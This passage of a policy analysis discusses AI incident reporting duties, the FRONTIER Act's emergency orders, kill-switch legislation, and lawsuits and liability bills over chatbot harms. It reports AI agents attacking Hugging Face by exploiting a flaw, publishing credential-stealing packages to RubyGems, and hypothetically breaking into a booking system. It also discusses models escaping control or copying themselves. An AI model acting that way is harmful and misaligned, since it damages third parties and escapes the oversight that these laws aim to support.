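| Illinois, if in force | Same argument | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | July 24 |
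| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Probably, for loss of control | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | July 24 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, if enacted | Probably, for evading oversight | Commerce Department | July 28 |
| European Union | Probably, on the European Commission's reading | European AI Office | "Without undue delay" |

OpenAI reported the incident to European regulators, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns against reading too much into that. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but this seems to mean physical property, and a literal reading would exclude this attack. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with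 hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A federal statute should make clear that the duty to report covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

### Too few reports or too many

A reporting duty can discourage developers from monitoring their models well, because those that monitor badly discover fewer incidents to report. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends that California require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also wants them to report events that anyone can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its controls, whether or not harm results. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so nobody would need to know how much computing power went into an internal one.

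A developer that detects an incident may not report it if the report could lead to fines or lawsuits. Aviation has a safe harbor that protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. Congress could bar regulators from using a report filed promptly as evidence in a penalty case, but still let them prove a violation from other records. This would mean fewer penalties but more information, which is probably a good trade while so little is known about how often models escape.

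The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also let the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report five days before OpenAI named its models. But the agencies are only required to review reports from developers, not those from the public.

Officials could also receive more reports than they can read. A spokesperson for the California office told Mission Local that the state law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so the term could arguably cover a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder. Under that reading, a developer that ran a million agent sessions a day would have to file ten reports a day if one session in 100,000 went wrong in some small way. Congress could limit the 72-hour deadline to incidents in which a model reaches an outside system, someone accesses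 the weights, or monitoring stops working. Developers could list smaller escapes and near misses in a quarterly summary.

A short deadline also produces incomplete reports. OpenAI added details to its July 21 account about a week later (Fortune, 2026), and more followed in August. But any other developers who use the software that OpenAI's models exploited need a warning within days, even from a company that can't yet explain what happened. A brief notice within 72 hours would provide that warning, and a full account within 30 days would supply the missing details.

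No current law or bill requires that full account. California requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Any follow-up is optional. The FRONTIER Act requires much the same, though Commerce could require more by regulation. Neither gives the agency that receives the reports its own power to demand records or question staff about an incident. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. The company limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The Institute for Law & AI wants California's office to have the power to compel records and testimony, and wants developers to preserve evidence for five years.

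The fines for missing a deadline also differ. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million for each day a report is late, so a developer that was 30 days late could owe $30 million. These fines would apply even to Birch, the invented laboratory with almost no revenue, while the states' main penalties would not. The state penalties also do not clearly grow with each day of delay.

### How an emergency order would work

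Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose the Secretary acts against Alder, the invented company that sells a coding assistant:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order on Alder |
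| March 11 | Last day for Alder to ask for an expedited hearing |
| April 10 | If Alder asked on March 11, last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| April 15 | Provisional order lapses after 45 days; Secretary issues a final order to replace it |
| July 14 | Final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary must give Alder notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. The final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. At the hearing, the Secretary must show Alder the information the order is based on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, but the Secretary can renew the order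 any number of times.

An order can be narrow. It might stop Alder from offering the model to new customers, or allow internal use only with a certain safeguard in place. Unless it provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so Alder could not avoid it by slightly changing and renaming the model.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term matters because the fine may be too small. A company that earned $20 million a day from a model would lose more by obeying the order than by paying the fine. The Attorney General could also get an injunction against the company without proving irreparable harm, which courts normally require.

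The U.S. House of Representatives' bill needs a clearer definition of its main term, "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend a model that has a material chance of contributing to a disaster in ten years, because the risk is already "present". Congress probably meant that the disaster itself must be close. It could require a finding that serious harm is likely to occur before ordinary enforcement could prevent it.

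This power would have been hard to use in the Hugging Face attack. The Secretary would have had to show a material risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. The attack was also over before OpenAI found that its models were involved, so an order could only have restricted what OpenAI did with them next. The Under Secretary who received OpenAI's incident report would have had no duty to pass it to the Secretary, because only an independent verification organization must refer an imminent danger.

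### The Fable incident and the President

In *Congress Should Do Something*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary, Bullock (2026) uses "Fable incident" to mean the June export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from the public. Bullock takes no position on whether the controls were wise. He objects that officials were apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers designed for other purposes, and that the company got no due process.

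Section 8 seems to be a response to this. It would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

The clause might not prevent another Fable incident, though, because whether it applies depends on the reason the government gives for acting. Officials could impose the same export controls but cite foreign access to hacking tools rather than an imminent catastrophe, and so avoid the finding, the hearing and the 90-day limit. A stronger clause would cover any restriction based on what a model can do, with listed exceptions for matters such as sanctions and ordinary export cases.

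A broader clause could also hinder the response to an emergency. Even the current wording could be read to bar FBI agents from shutting down servers running an out-of-control model unless Commerce had issued an order first. The bill should let law enforcement stop an attack in progress and give the Secretary a day or two to take over.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and Amodei's plan

An order to shut down a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced in July with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off users and suspend risky accounts. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement.

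*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order measures ranging from throttling a model's abilities to shutting it down completely. Disobeying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Developers would also have to report certain incidents to the department and preserve evidence, including the model's weights.

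The bill generally covers systems built with more than $100 million of computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Birch would again be exempt, although a laboratory that doesn't release its model may need a shutdown mechanism as much as any other. No shutdown mechanism can stop open-weight models that others have downloaded, or copies that a model has made of itself on someone else's computers.

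Amodei's November plan would let the government block a training run before the danger became imminent. The FRONTIER Act also covers development, but the Secretary could rarely use that power because a half-trained model will seldom pose an imminent risk. The drawback of Amodei's plan is that officials would have to predict the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. They would make more mistakes, and nobody could test the blocked model to check whether they were right.

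### Error, political misuse and the courts

A mistaken order under section 8 could be expensive. A company that earned $20 million a day from a model would lose $900 million over 45 days, and the bill provides no compensation. Customers would lose the model too, including any who used it to defend their networks. Narrow orders, and a chance for the developer to fix the problem before an order is issued, would reduce these losses. The Secretary must also withdraw an order once the risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks for it to be lifted.

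Political misuse is harder to guard against. The Secretary of Commerce serves the President, chooses the hearing officer, and must consult only the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary also appoints. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why companies might worry. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a separate law. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the majority's broad reading of that law could let officials pressure companies by threatening to designate them.

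The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against abuse of emergency orders. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. But the Secretary can keep provisional orders secret from the public, and a private threat to issue one would leave no record. Requiring the Secretary to publish provisional orders within a week, with dangerous details removed, would make them harder to abuse.

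Only the federal district court in Washington could review an order, and only once the order was final, which might be 45 days after the developer had to stop. The court could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Appeals would go to the appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's designation.

The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. This exception may not cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation, the kind of claim that Anthropic won in California. If it doesn't, a company might have to wait until the provisional order ends before a judge would hear the claim.

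Judges know less than the agency about frontier models, and a judge who suspended a provisional order by mistake could allow the disaster it was meant to prevent. That is a good reason to keep the order in force while a court considers it, but a weaker reason to prevent review for 45 days. Congress could let the court examine the order within a week, read classified evidence in private, and suspend the order only if the Secretary had no reasonable basis for it or had issued it to punish the company.

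## How people harmed by AI can sue today

An emergency order can stop a model from doing more harm, but it does not compensate people the model has already hurt. They have to sue, and because there is no federal liability statute for AI, they must rely on negligence, product liability and general statutes such as consumer-protection laws. A few states have begun to change the rules for AI, but most cases now in court rely on law that judges developed for cars, drugs and machinery.

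A court can order a developer to pay damages or civil penalties. Damages compensate the injured person for the loss, while civil penalties go to the state and punish a violation. If California won the maximum $1 million penalty from a developer under SB 53, a family that lost someone to the same failure would get none of it. The family would have to bring its own case and prove more than the state did.

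### The four parts of a negligence claim

Someone who sues for negligence must show that each of these is more likely true than not:

1. Duty: the defendant owed the victim reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant did not take that care.
3. Cause: the failure led to the injury, and by a direct enough route for the law to count it.
4. Damage: the victim suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

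Breach is hard to prove because the industry has few settled practices to compare a developer's conduct with. Causation can be even harder to prove. If a developer left out a filter that would have stopped only 30% of conversations like the one that preceded a user's suicide, the family may be able to show carelessness, but not that the filter would probably have saved the user.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

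Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the company was. But courts have traditionally not applied this rule to services or ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting its encyclopedia. The same court thought aircraft navigation charts were different, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. A chatbot can resemble either the encyclopedia or the chart, depending on how it is used.

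The best-known ruling on AI came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. The company argued that strict liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando denied the company's motion to dismiss. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

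That line is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is plainly a matter of design. It is harder to apply to a sentence the chatbot wrote to the boy, because the sentence looks like expression but the company's design choices made the chatbot likely to write it.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage a judge must assume the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective. No jury will now decide that question, because Garcia and four related suits settled in principle in January 2026 on confidential terms, according to Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). Conway's ruling may persuade other judges, but it does not bind them.

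### How to prove a defect

In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT caused his suicide. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states instead require the plaintiff to show that a safer design was feasible. For example, a plaintiff might propose that a chatbot end every conversation about methods of suicide. The developer could answer that this would also cut off people who are safer while they keep talking.

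A defect in an AI model is also hard to prove, because nobody can read it directly from the model's weights the way an engineer can take apart a failed brake. The same message can get a different answer each time, and the developer may have replaced the model before the case reaches court. The plaintiff's experts would want to replay the conversation a few thousand times on the original version, then again with the missing safeguard added, and compare how often each version gave the dangerous answer. They can do this only if the developer has kept the old weights and a judge gives them access.

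Similar suits have multiplied. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) describes one over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, whose family blames an upgrade to the model GPT-4o. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more on October 14 and expect them to join the coordinated cases. No court appears to have decided yet, in Raine or in the coordinated cases, whether ChatGPT was defective.

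### When the user commits a crime

A company ordinarily has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, and even if the company was careless, a court can find that the crime, rather than the carelessness, legally caused the injury. The main exception is when the risk of that crime is what made the company's act careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock on the front door can still be liable when a burglar walks in.

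Courts are now applying these rules to chatbots. Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) accuses OpenAI of releasing a product that "actively assisted and encouraged" the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In September, OpenAI argued in another woman's suit over the same attack that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The judge does not appear to have ruled on that argument.

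The argument is stronger for a chatbot developer than for a therapist, who knows the patient, but weaker than for a gun maker. The developer usually has a record of what the user typed and may already run software that scans it for threats. But if developers had a duty to act on those scans, police might visit some users who had typed nothing threatening. If the software wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000, a service with a billion conversations a day would flag 10,000 harmless ones daily.

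Lyons v. OpenAI is a federal case over a murder-suicide. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss it in favor of a similar case in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The plaintiff's law firm, Hagens Berman, accurately lists this as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but Seeborg decided only that the case could go ahead in his court, not whether OpenAI was to blame.

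### Developers, suppliers and deployers

Garcia also sued Google. She alleged that Character.AI's founders had first built its model at Google, that Google supplied the cloud computing the app could not exist without, and that Google's own researchers had warned about such models. Conway let her argue that Google had made a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped distribute it. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done to fix the problems.

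People harmed by AI may also be able to sue the deployer, a business that builds its own service on a developer's model. Suppose a clinic builds a symptom checker on a general-purpose model and deletes the standard instruction to recommend emergency care. A patient with chest pain follows its advice to rest and dies. The family can sue both the clinic and the developer. The developer would argue that it supplied a sound component and the clinic made it dangerous, while the clinic would argue that any decent model should recommend an ambulance for chest pain.

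The contract between the two companies may cap what the developer owes the clinic at a year's fees, or make the clinic cover the developer's losses, so a small clinic can end up paying for a large developer's mistake. The contract can't take away the family's claim, because the family never signed it.

In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI relied on the terms its users agree to, which require parental consent for users under 18, forbid the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and limit the company's liability. Such terms don't always protect a company, because minors can generally cancel their contracts and courts are reluctant to let a company use a contract to avoid responsibility for physical injury. Clauses that send disputes to private arbitration also may not protect every company involved in supplying an AI product. A federal judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration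 in an antitrust case, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

A developer can't shift the blame to the model, because a model can't be a defendant. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that when an AI agent gets into a computer, a person is doing the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt's *Negligence stories* notes that it is hard to work out which person. The hacking law also requires intent, so the victim of an accidental escape, such as Hugging Face, would probably do better with a negligence claim.

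### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects an online service from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network.

Section 230 may not cover chatbots' answers, because it protects a company only from liability for other people's content. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content counts as its provider. Most courts would probably find a chatbot's developer at least partly responsible for its answers, because the model composes sentences that no one else has written. The developer could argue that the answers come from the user's prompt and from text that other people wrote. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

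The defense is strongest where a company only passes on other people's material. A California judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe when it carried scam apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs may amend the suit. Their theory resembles a claim that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, but the scams came from outside developers, while ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model.

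On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense to liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*. The ruling let about 2,400 suits over social media addiction proceed without deciding whether Section 230 bars them (Stanciuc 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). Techdirt's Mike Masnick objects that the statute's real value was in ending bad cases early. A chatbot developer that loses a Section 230 motion in a federal court in the Ninth Circuit may therefore have to wait until the end of the case to appeal, after paying for document searches and perhaps a trial.

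### The First Amendment

Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech, which its users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Courthouse News reported. In her view, the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

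The judge left open whether chatbot output is speech, and free-speech advocates object even to that. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling "misses the mark". They have a point, because people read a chatbot's answers for information and ideas, much as they read a book, and a government that could punish any answer it disliked would have a powerful tool of censorship.

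But a finding that the output is speech would not end these cases. In 1997 another federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions, because the First Amendment does not protect knowingly helping someone commit a crime. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that case, that it meant to help killers, which an AI developer is unlikely to do. A plaintiff would do better to challenge failures that involve no expression, such as a missing age check or an alert that reached nobody. In October a widow suing over the Florida State shooting told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

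### Suits by state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states sued on October 14, and Texas followed (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). OpenAI had moved Florida's case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

The eight states mainly claim that OpenAI deceived the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A state that sues over deception usually does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death. Instead, it compares what the company said with what it knew. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix, so red teaming can itself become grounds for a lawsuit.

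OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, not one company.

The states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The maximum total would be $1 billion if a court counted 20,000 conversations as separate violations, but $50,000 if it counted one misleading advertisement. A state can sometimes also win refunds for consumers, but refunding a $20 subscription would not compensate someone for an injury.

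| Case | What a court has decided | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | May 2025: all claims but one may proceed; the app can be a product | Settled in principle, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | No known ruling on the merits | Pending |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | February 2026: twelve California suits coordinated | Pending; more suits expected to join |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | April 2026: federal case may run alongside the state one | Pending |
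| Florida State University shooting suits | No known ruling on OpenAI's motion of September 2026 | Pending |
| State attorneys general v. OpenAI | September 2026: Florida's case returned to state court | Pending |

### A stolen model and a hospital network

Most of these cases involve a company's own customers. People harmed by a stolen model would have a harder time suing, even if the developer had been careless.

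Alder, the invented company that sells a coding assistant, promises in its published framework to limit how much data can leave the servers that hold its weights, and to run a red-team attack on its own network every six months. It never installs the limit, and it skips the spring test to meet a launch date. In June a criminal group buys a contractor's password and copies the weights. The group trains the copy to stop refusing requests, uses it to break into a network of six California hospitals, and locks their records. The hospitals turn ambulances away for nine days. A woman having a stroke dies on the longer drive, and the hospitals lose $90 million. Nobody can find the criminals, so her family and the hospitals sue Alder.

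Strict liability would probably fail at once, because it covers products that a company puts on the market and Alder never sold its weights, so the claim would have to be negligence. Section 230 and the First Amendment would hardly matter, since the complaint is about an unguarded file and not the model's output to a customer.

**Duty.** Neither the woman nor the hospitals had any dealings with Alder. In 1954 California's Supreme Court held that a driver who left the keys in her car owed no duty to a man hit by the thief who took it. A year later it held that the owners of an unlocked bulldozer did owe a duty to people whom intruders might injure with it, because a runaway bulldozer is so dangerous. Alder would compare its weights to the car, and the family would compare them to the bulldozer. Alder's framework would help the family, because it cites cyberattacks as a reason to guard the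 weights. But a judge might hesitate to hold that a developer owes a duty to everyone in the country who depends on a computer, and could dismiss the case on this ground before anyone sees Alder's records.

**Breach** is the family's strongest element. Alder's broken promise is good evidence that it knew of the danger and thought the precaution practical, but it does not prove negligence, because companies don't set the legal standard of care. The skipped test may persuade a jury even more, especially if an email shows that a manager dropped it to meet the launch date.

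Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose the data limit would have cost $5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 1%, and a theft would do $500 million of damage on average. The limit would then prevent 3% of $500 million, or $15 million, in expected harm each year, which is more than it would cost, so by that measure leaving it out was careless.

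Using a framework as evidence has an awkward side effect, because a rival that made no commitments can't be accused of breaking them. The family could still use other developers' documents against such a rival. For example, Anthropic has said publicly that it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which suggests that the precaution was available. The rival also couldn't defend itself just by showing that most of the industry did no better. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though few tugs carried them.

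California also presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The family could argue that SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks, is such a law, but no court has decided whether it is.

To prove causation, the family must show that the missing limit or the skipped test made the theft possible. This is easier to show for the limit, because with one in place a thief would have needed months to copy a file that large. The test would have helped only if it had found the weak password and Alder had then fixed it.

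Next, the family must show that the attack would have failed without the stolen model. The criminals might have broken in with a free open-weight model, or with no AI at all. If the family's expert admitted that a free model would probably have worked, the claim would fail. Investigators might not be able to tell which model the criminals used unless they found the group's servers.

The crime may not break the chain of causation, because the security was meant to prevent theft and misuse. But the hospitals' failure to patch their own software could shift some of the blame to them. If the case got past the question of duty, it would probably fail on whether the stolen model made a difference to the harm.

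**Damage.** The law plainly compensates the family for the woman's death. Most of the hospitals' $90 million is lost income, and courts generally reject negligence claims for lost income when there is no injury or property damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby. The hospitals could argue that their locked records count as damaged property, but courts are divided on that question.

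Suppose the family wins anyway. The jury puts the family's financial losses at $1 million and the loss of her companionship at $4 million, and assigns 20% of the fault to Alder, 10% to the hospitals and 70% to the criminals. In California, Alder could owe the whole $1 million but only its 20% share of the $4 million, or $1.8 million in total. Any penalty the Attorney General won under SB 53 would go to the state. The hospitals would probably recover nothing from Alder for their lost income.

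## Changing liability by statute: state experiments and federal bills

Judges made most of the rules that would defeat the claims against Alder, and a legislature can change them. It can reduce what an injured person must prove, take away a defense, or protect companies that meet certain conditions. Legislators have tried all three for AI since 2024, but most of the attempts have failed, stalled or been narrowed.

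| Measure | Effect on a lawsuit | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Bars the defense that the AI acted on its own | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Developer can be liable however careful it was | Failed in the 2026 session |
| New York's Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act | Developer of a large model strictly liable to non-users | In committee since January 2026, as far as is known |
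| AI LEAD Act (federal) | New right to sue, including strict liability for defects | Introduced September 2025; no known progress |
| Senator Blackburn's draft (federal) | Same grounds for suing as the AI LEAD Act | Apparently still a draft |
| Texas TRAIGA | Defense for violations found by testing, in state enforcement only | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Utah's AI laws | Lower penalties and some defenses, on conditions | In force |
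| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Defense for violations found and cured | Replaced May 2026 |
| California SB 813, early version | Protection for certified models | Signed in 2026 as a law on auditors |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield against claims over catastrophes | Stalled since May 2026 |
| RISE Act (federal) | Immunity when professionals use the AI | Introduced June 2025; no known progress |

### A defense that California abolished

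California's AB 316, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. Labor unions supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*.

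A plaintiff must still prove every part of a negligence claim. In a suit over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could not argue that its agents had acted alone, but it could make the nearly identical argument that nobody could have foreseen them finding an unknown software flaw. The law probably matters more in suits against businesses that use AI, such as clinics or landlords, and would otherwise simply blame the software. Utah has had a similar rule for its consumer-protection laws since 2024.

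### Liability without carelessness

Rhode Island legislators proposed a much bigger change. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have made their developers strictly liable to injured people who were not using the model, on two conditions:

1. The model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong, such as trespass) or a crime if a sane adult did it.
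2. Neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended this or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a cheap room, and the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system to get a discount. The developer would owe the hotel for its losses, because a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime and the user had no reason to expect it. The hotel would not have to identify what the developer did wrong. The court would presume that the model had the intent a person acting the same way would have had, unless the developer persuaded the court otherwise.

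The developer would have had two defenses. One was that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job, for example, if it missed a tumor that a competent radiologist would also have missed. The other was that the model only performed worse than the user hoped and did nothing that would be wrongful if a person did it.

The sponsors revived the idea in February 2026 with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which dropped the size threshold and the limit to non-users. It also made the two defenses absolute, so they would defeat claims under existing law too. If a developer left out a cheap fix that would have saved a patient, but its AI still did as well as a competent doctor, the patient's family could argue today that leaving out the fix was careless. Under H 8052 the family would have lost, although the bill was meant to help people like them. The defenses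 also refer to a "covered model", a term the 2026 text no longer defines.

A committee held the bill for further study on March 26, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the bills that failed.

In testimony for TechNet, Gilrein (2026) argued that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". That is wrong for a company that can pay for the harm it does, because each accident it prevents saves it money. TechNet's objection to the definition of "developer" was stronger, because a hobbyist who fine-tuned a free model would have taken on the same liability as OpenAI.

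New York's version, summarized in BillTrack50's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), keeps to large models and non-users, like the first Rhode Island text.

Neither Rhode Island bill would have helped the family suing Alder, because both exclude harm that the user intended, and the criminals who stole Alder's model intended the attack. A legislature that wanted strict liability for stolen models would have to write a separate clause.

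### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the main federal liability bill on September 29, 2025. Their *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products and let an injured person sue the developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or, under strict liability, a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared this right to a parent's right to sue the maker of a defective toy car.

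Several provisions would help with problems that plaintiffs have in court now:

- A jury could infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily come from defects. This would help when nobody can trace a dangerous answer to a flaw in the weights.
- Financial injury would count as harm, which courts often reject in negligence cases.
- "Design" would include training and testing, so a plaintiff could sue over careless red teaming.
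- Terms of service could not waive a user's rights, unreasonably limit liability or, it seems, force disputes into arbitration.
- If the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the business that deployed the AI could be liable in its place.

The last provision gives victims someone to sue, at the expense of deployers that may have done nothing wrong.

The bill has no size threshold, and its definition of AI covers a good deal of ordinary software. It seems meant to protect businesses as well as consumers, since two of its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but it lets only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. The six hospitals in the Alder case would not qualify. The family could sue, but would have trouble arguing that a missing limit on outgoing data is part of the product's design. Congress could fix that second problem by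 adding failure to protect the weights as a fifth ground for liability.

A plaintiff who claims careless design would have to show that a reasonable safer design existed, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". That requirement does not apply to the strict-liability ground, so a plaintiff might avoid it by suing on that ground. The text should specify whether that is allowed.

As of August 2026, Steptoe still listed the bill as introduced, with no further action. It will lapse when this Congress ends. Legislators introduced similar state bills in 2026, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) and the Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026), but neither appears to have become law.

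The liability title of Senator Marsha Blackburn's much longer bill has the same four grounds. According to the National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), the federal Attorney General, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue on these grounds. The bill would also require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce that requirement. As of January 2026, Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill.

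### Defenses that reward testing

Some states protect companies that look for their own mistakes. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bans a short list of uses, such as building AI in order to encourage self-harm (Texas Legislature, 2025). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company can cure to $200,000 for one it can't, with daily fines for continuing violations, according to the law firm Benesch.

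Under the Texas statute, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback, red teaming or following state guidelines. Law firms differ on the role of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. Baker Botts lists compliance with the framework as a separate defense, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes it as a condition for using a defense based on the company's own risk review. The second reading fits the statute better because the framework and the internal review appear in the same clause. A company that adopted the framework but never reviewed its system would therefore have no defense on that ground.

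The Texas defense gives companies a reason to test, but it depends on how the company found the violation and doesn't require the company to fix it. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation. The defense has no effect on an injured person's lawsuit, since it applies only to the state's own cases and the act creates no private right to sue.

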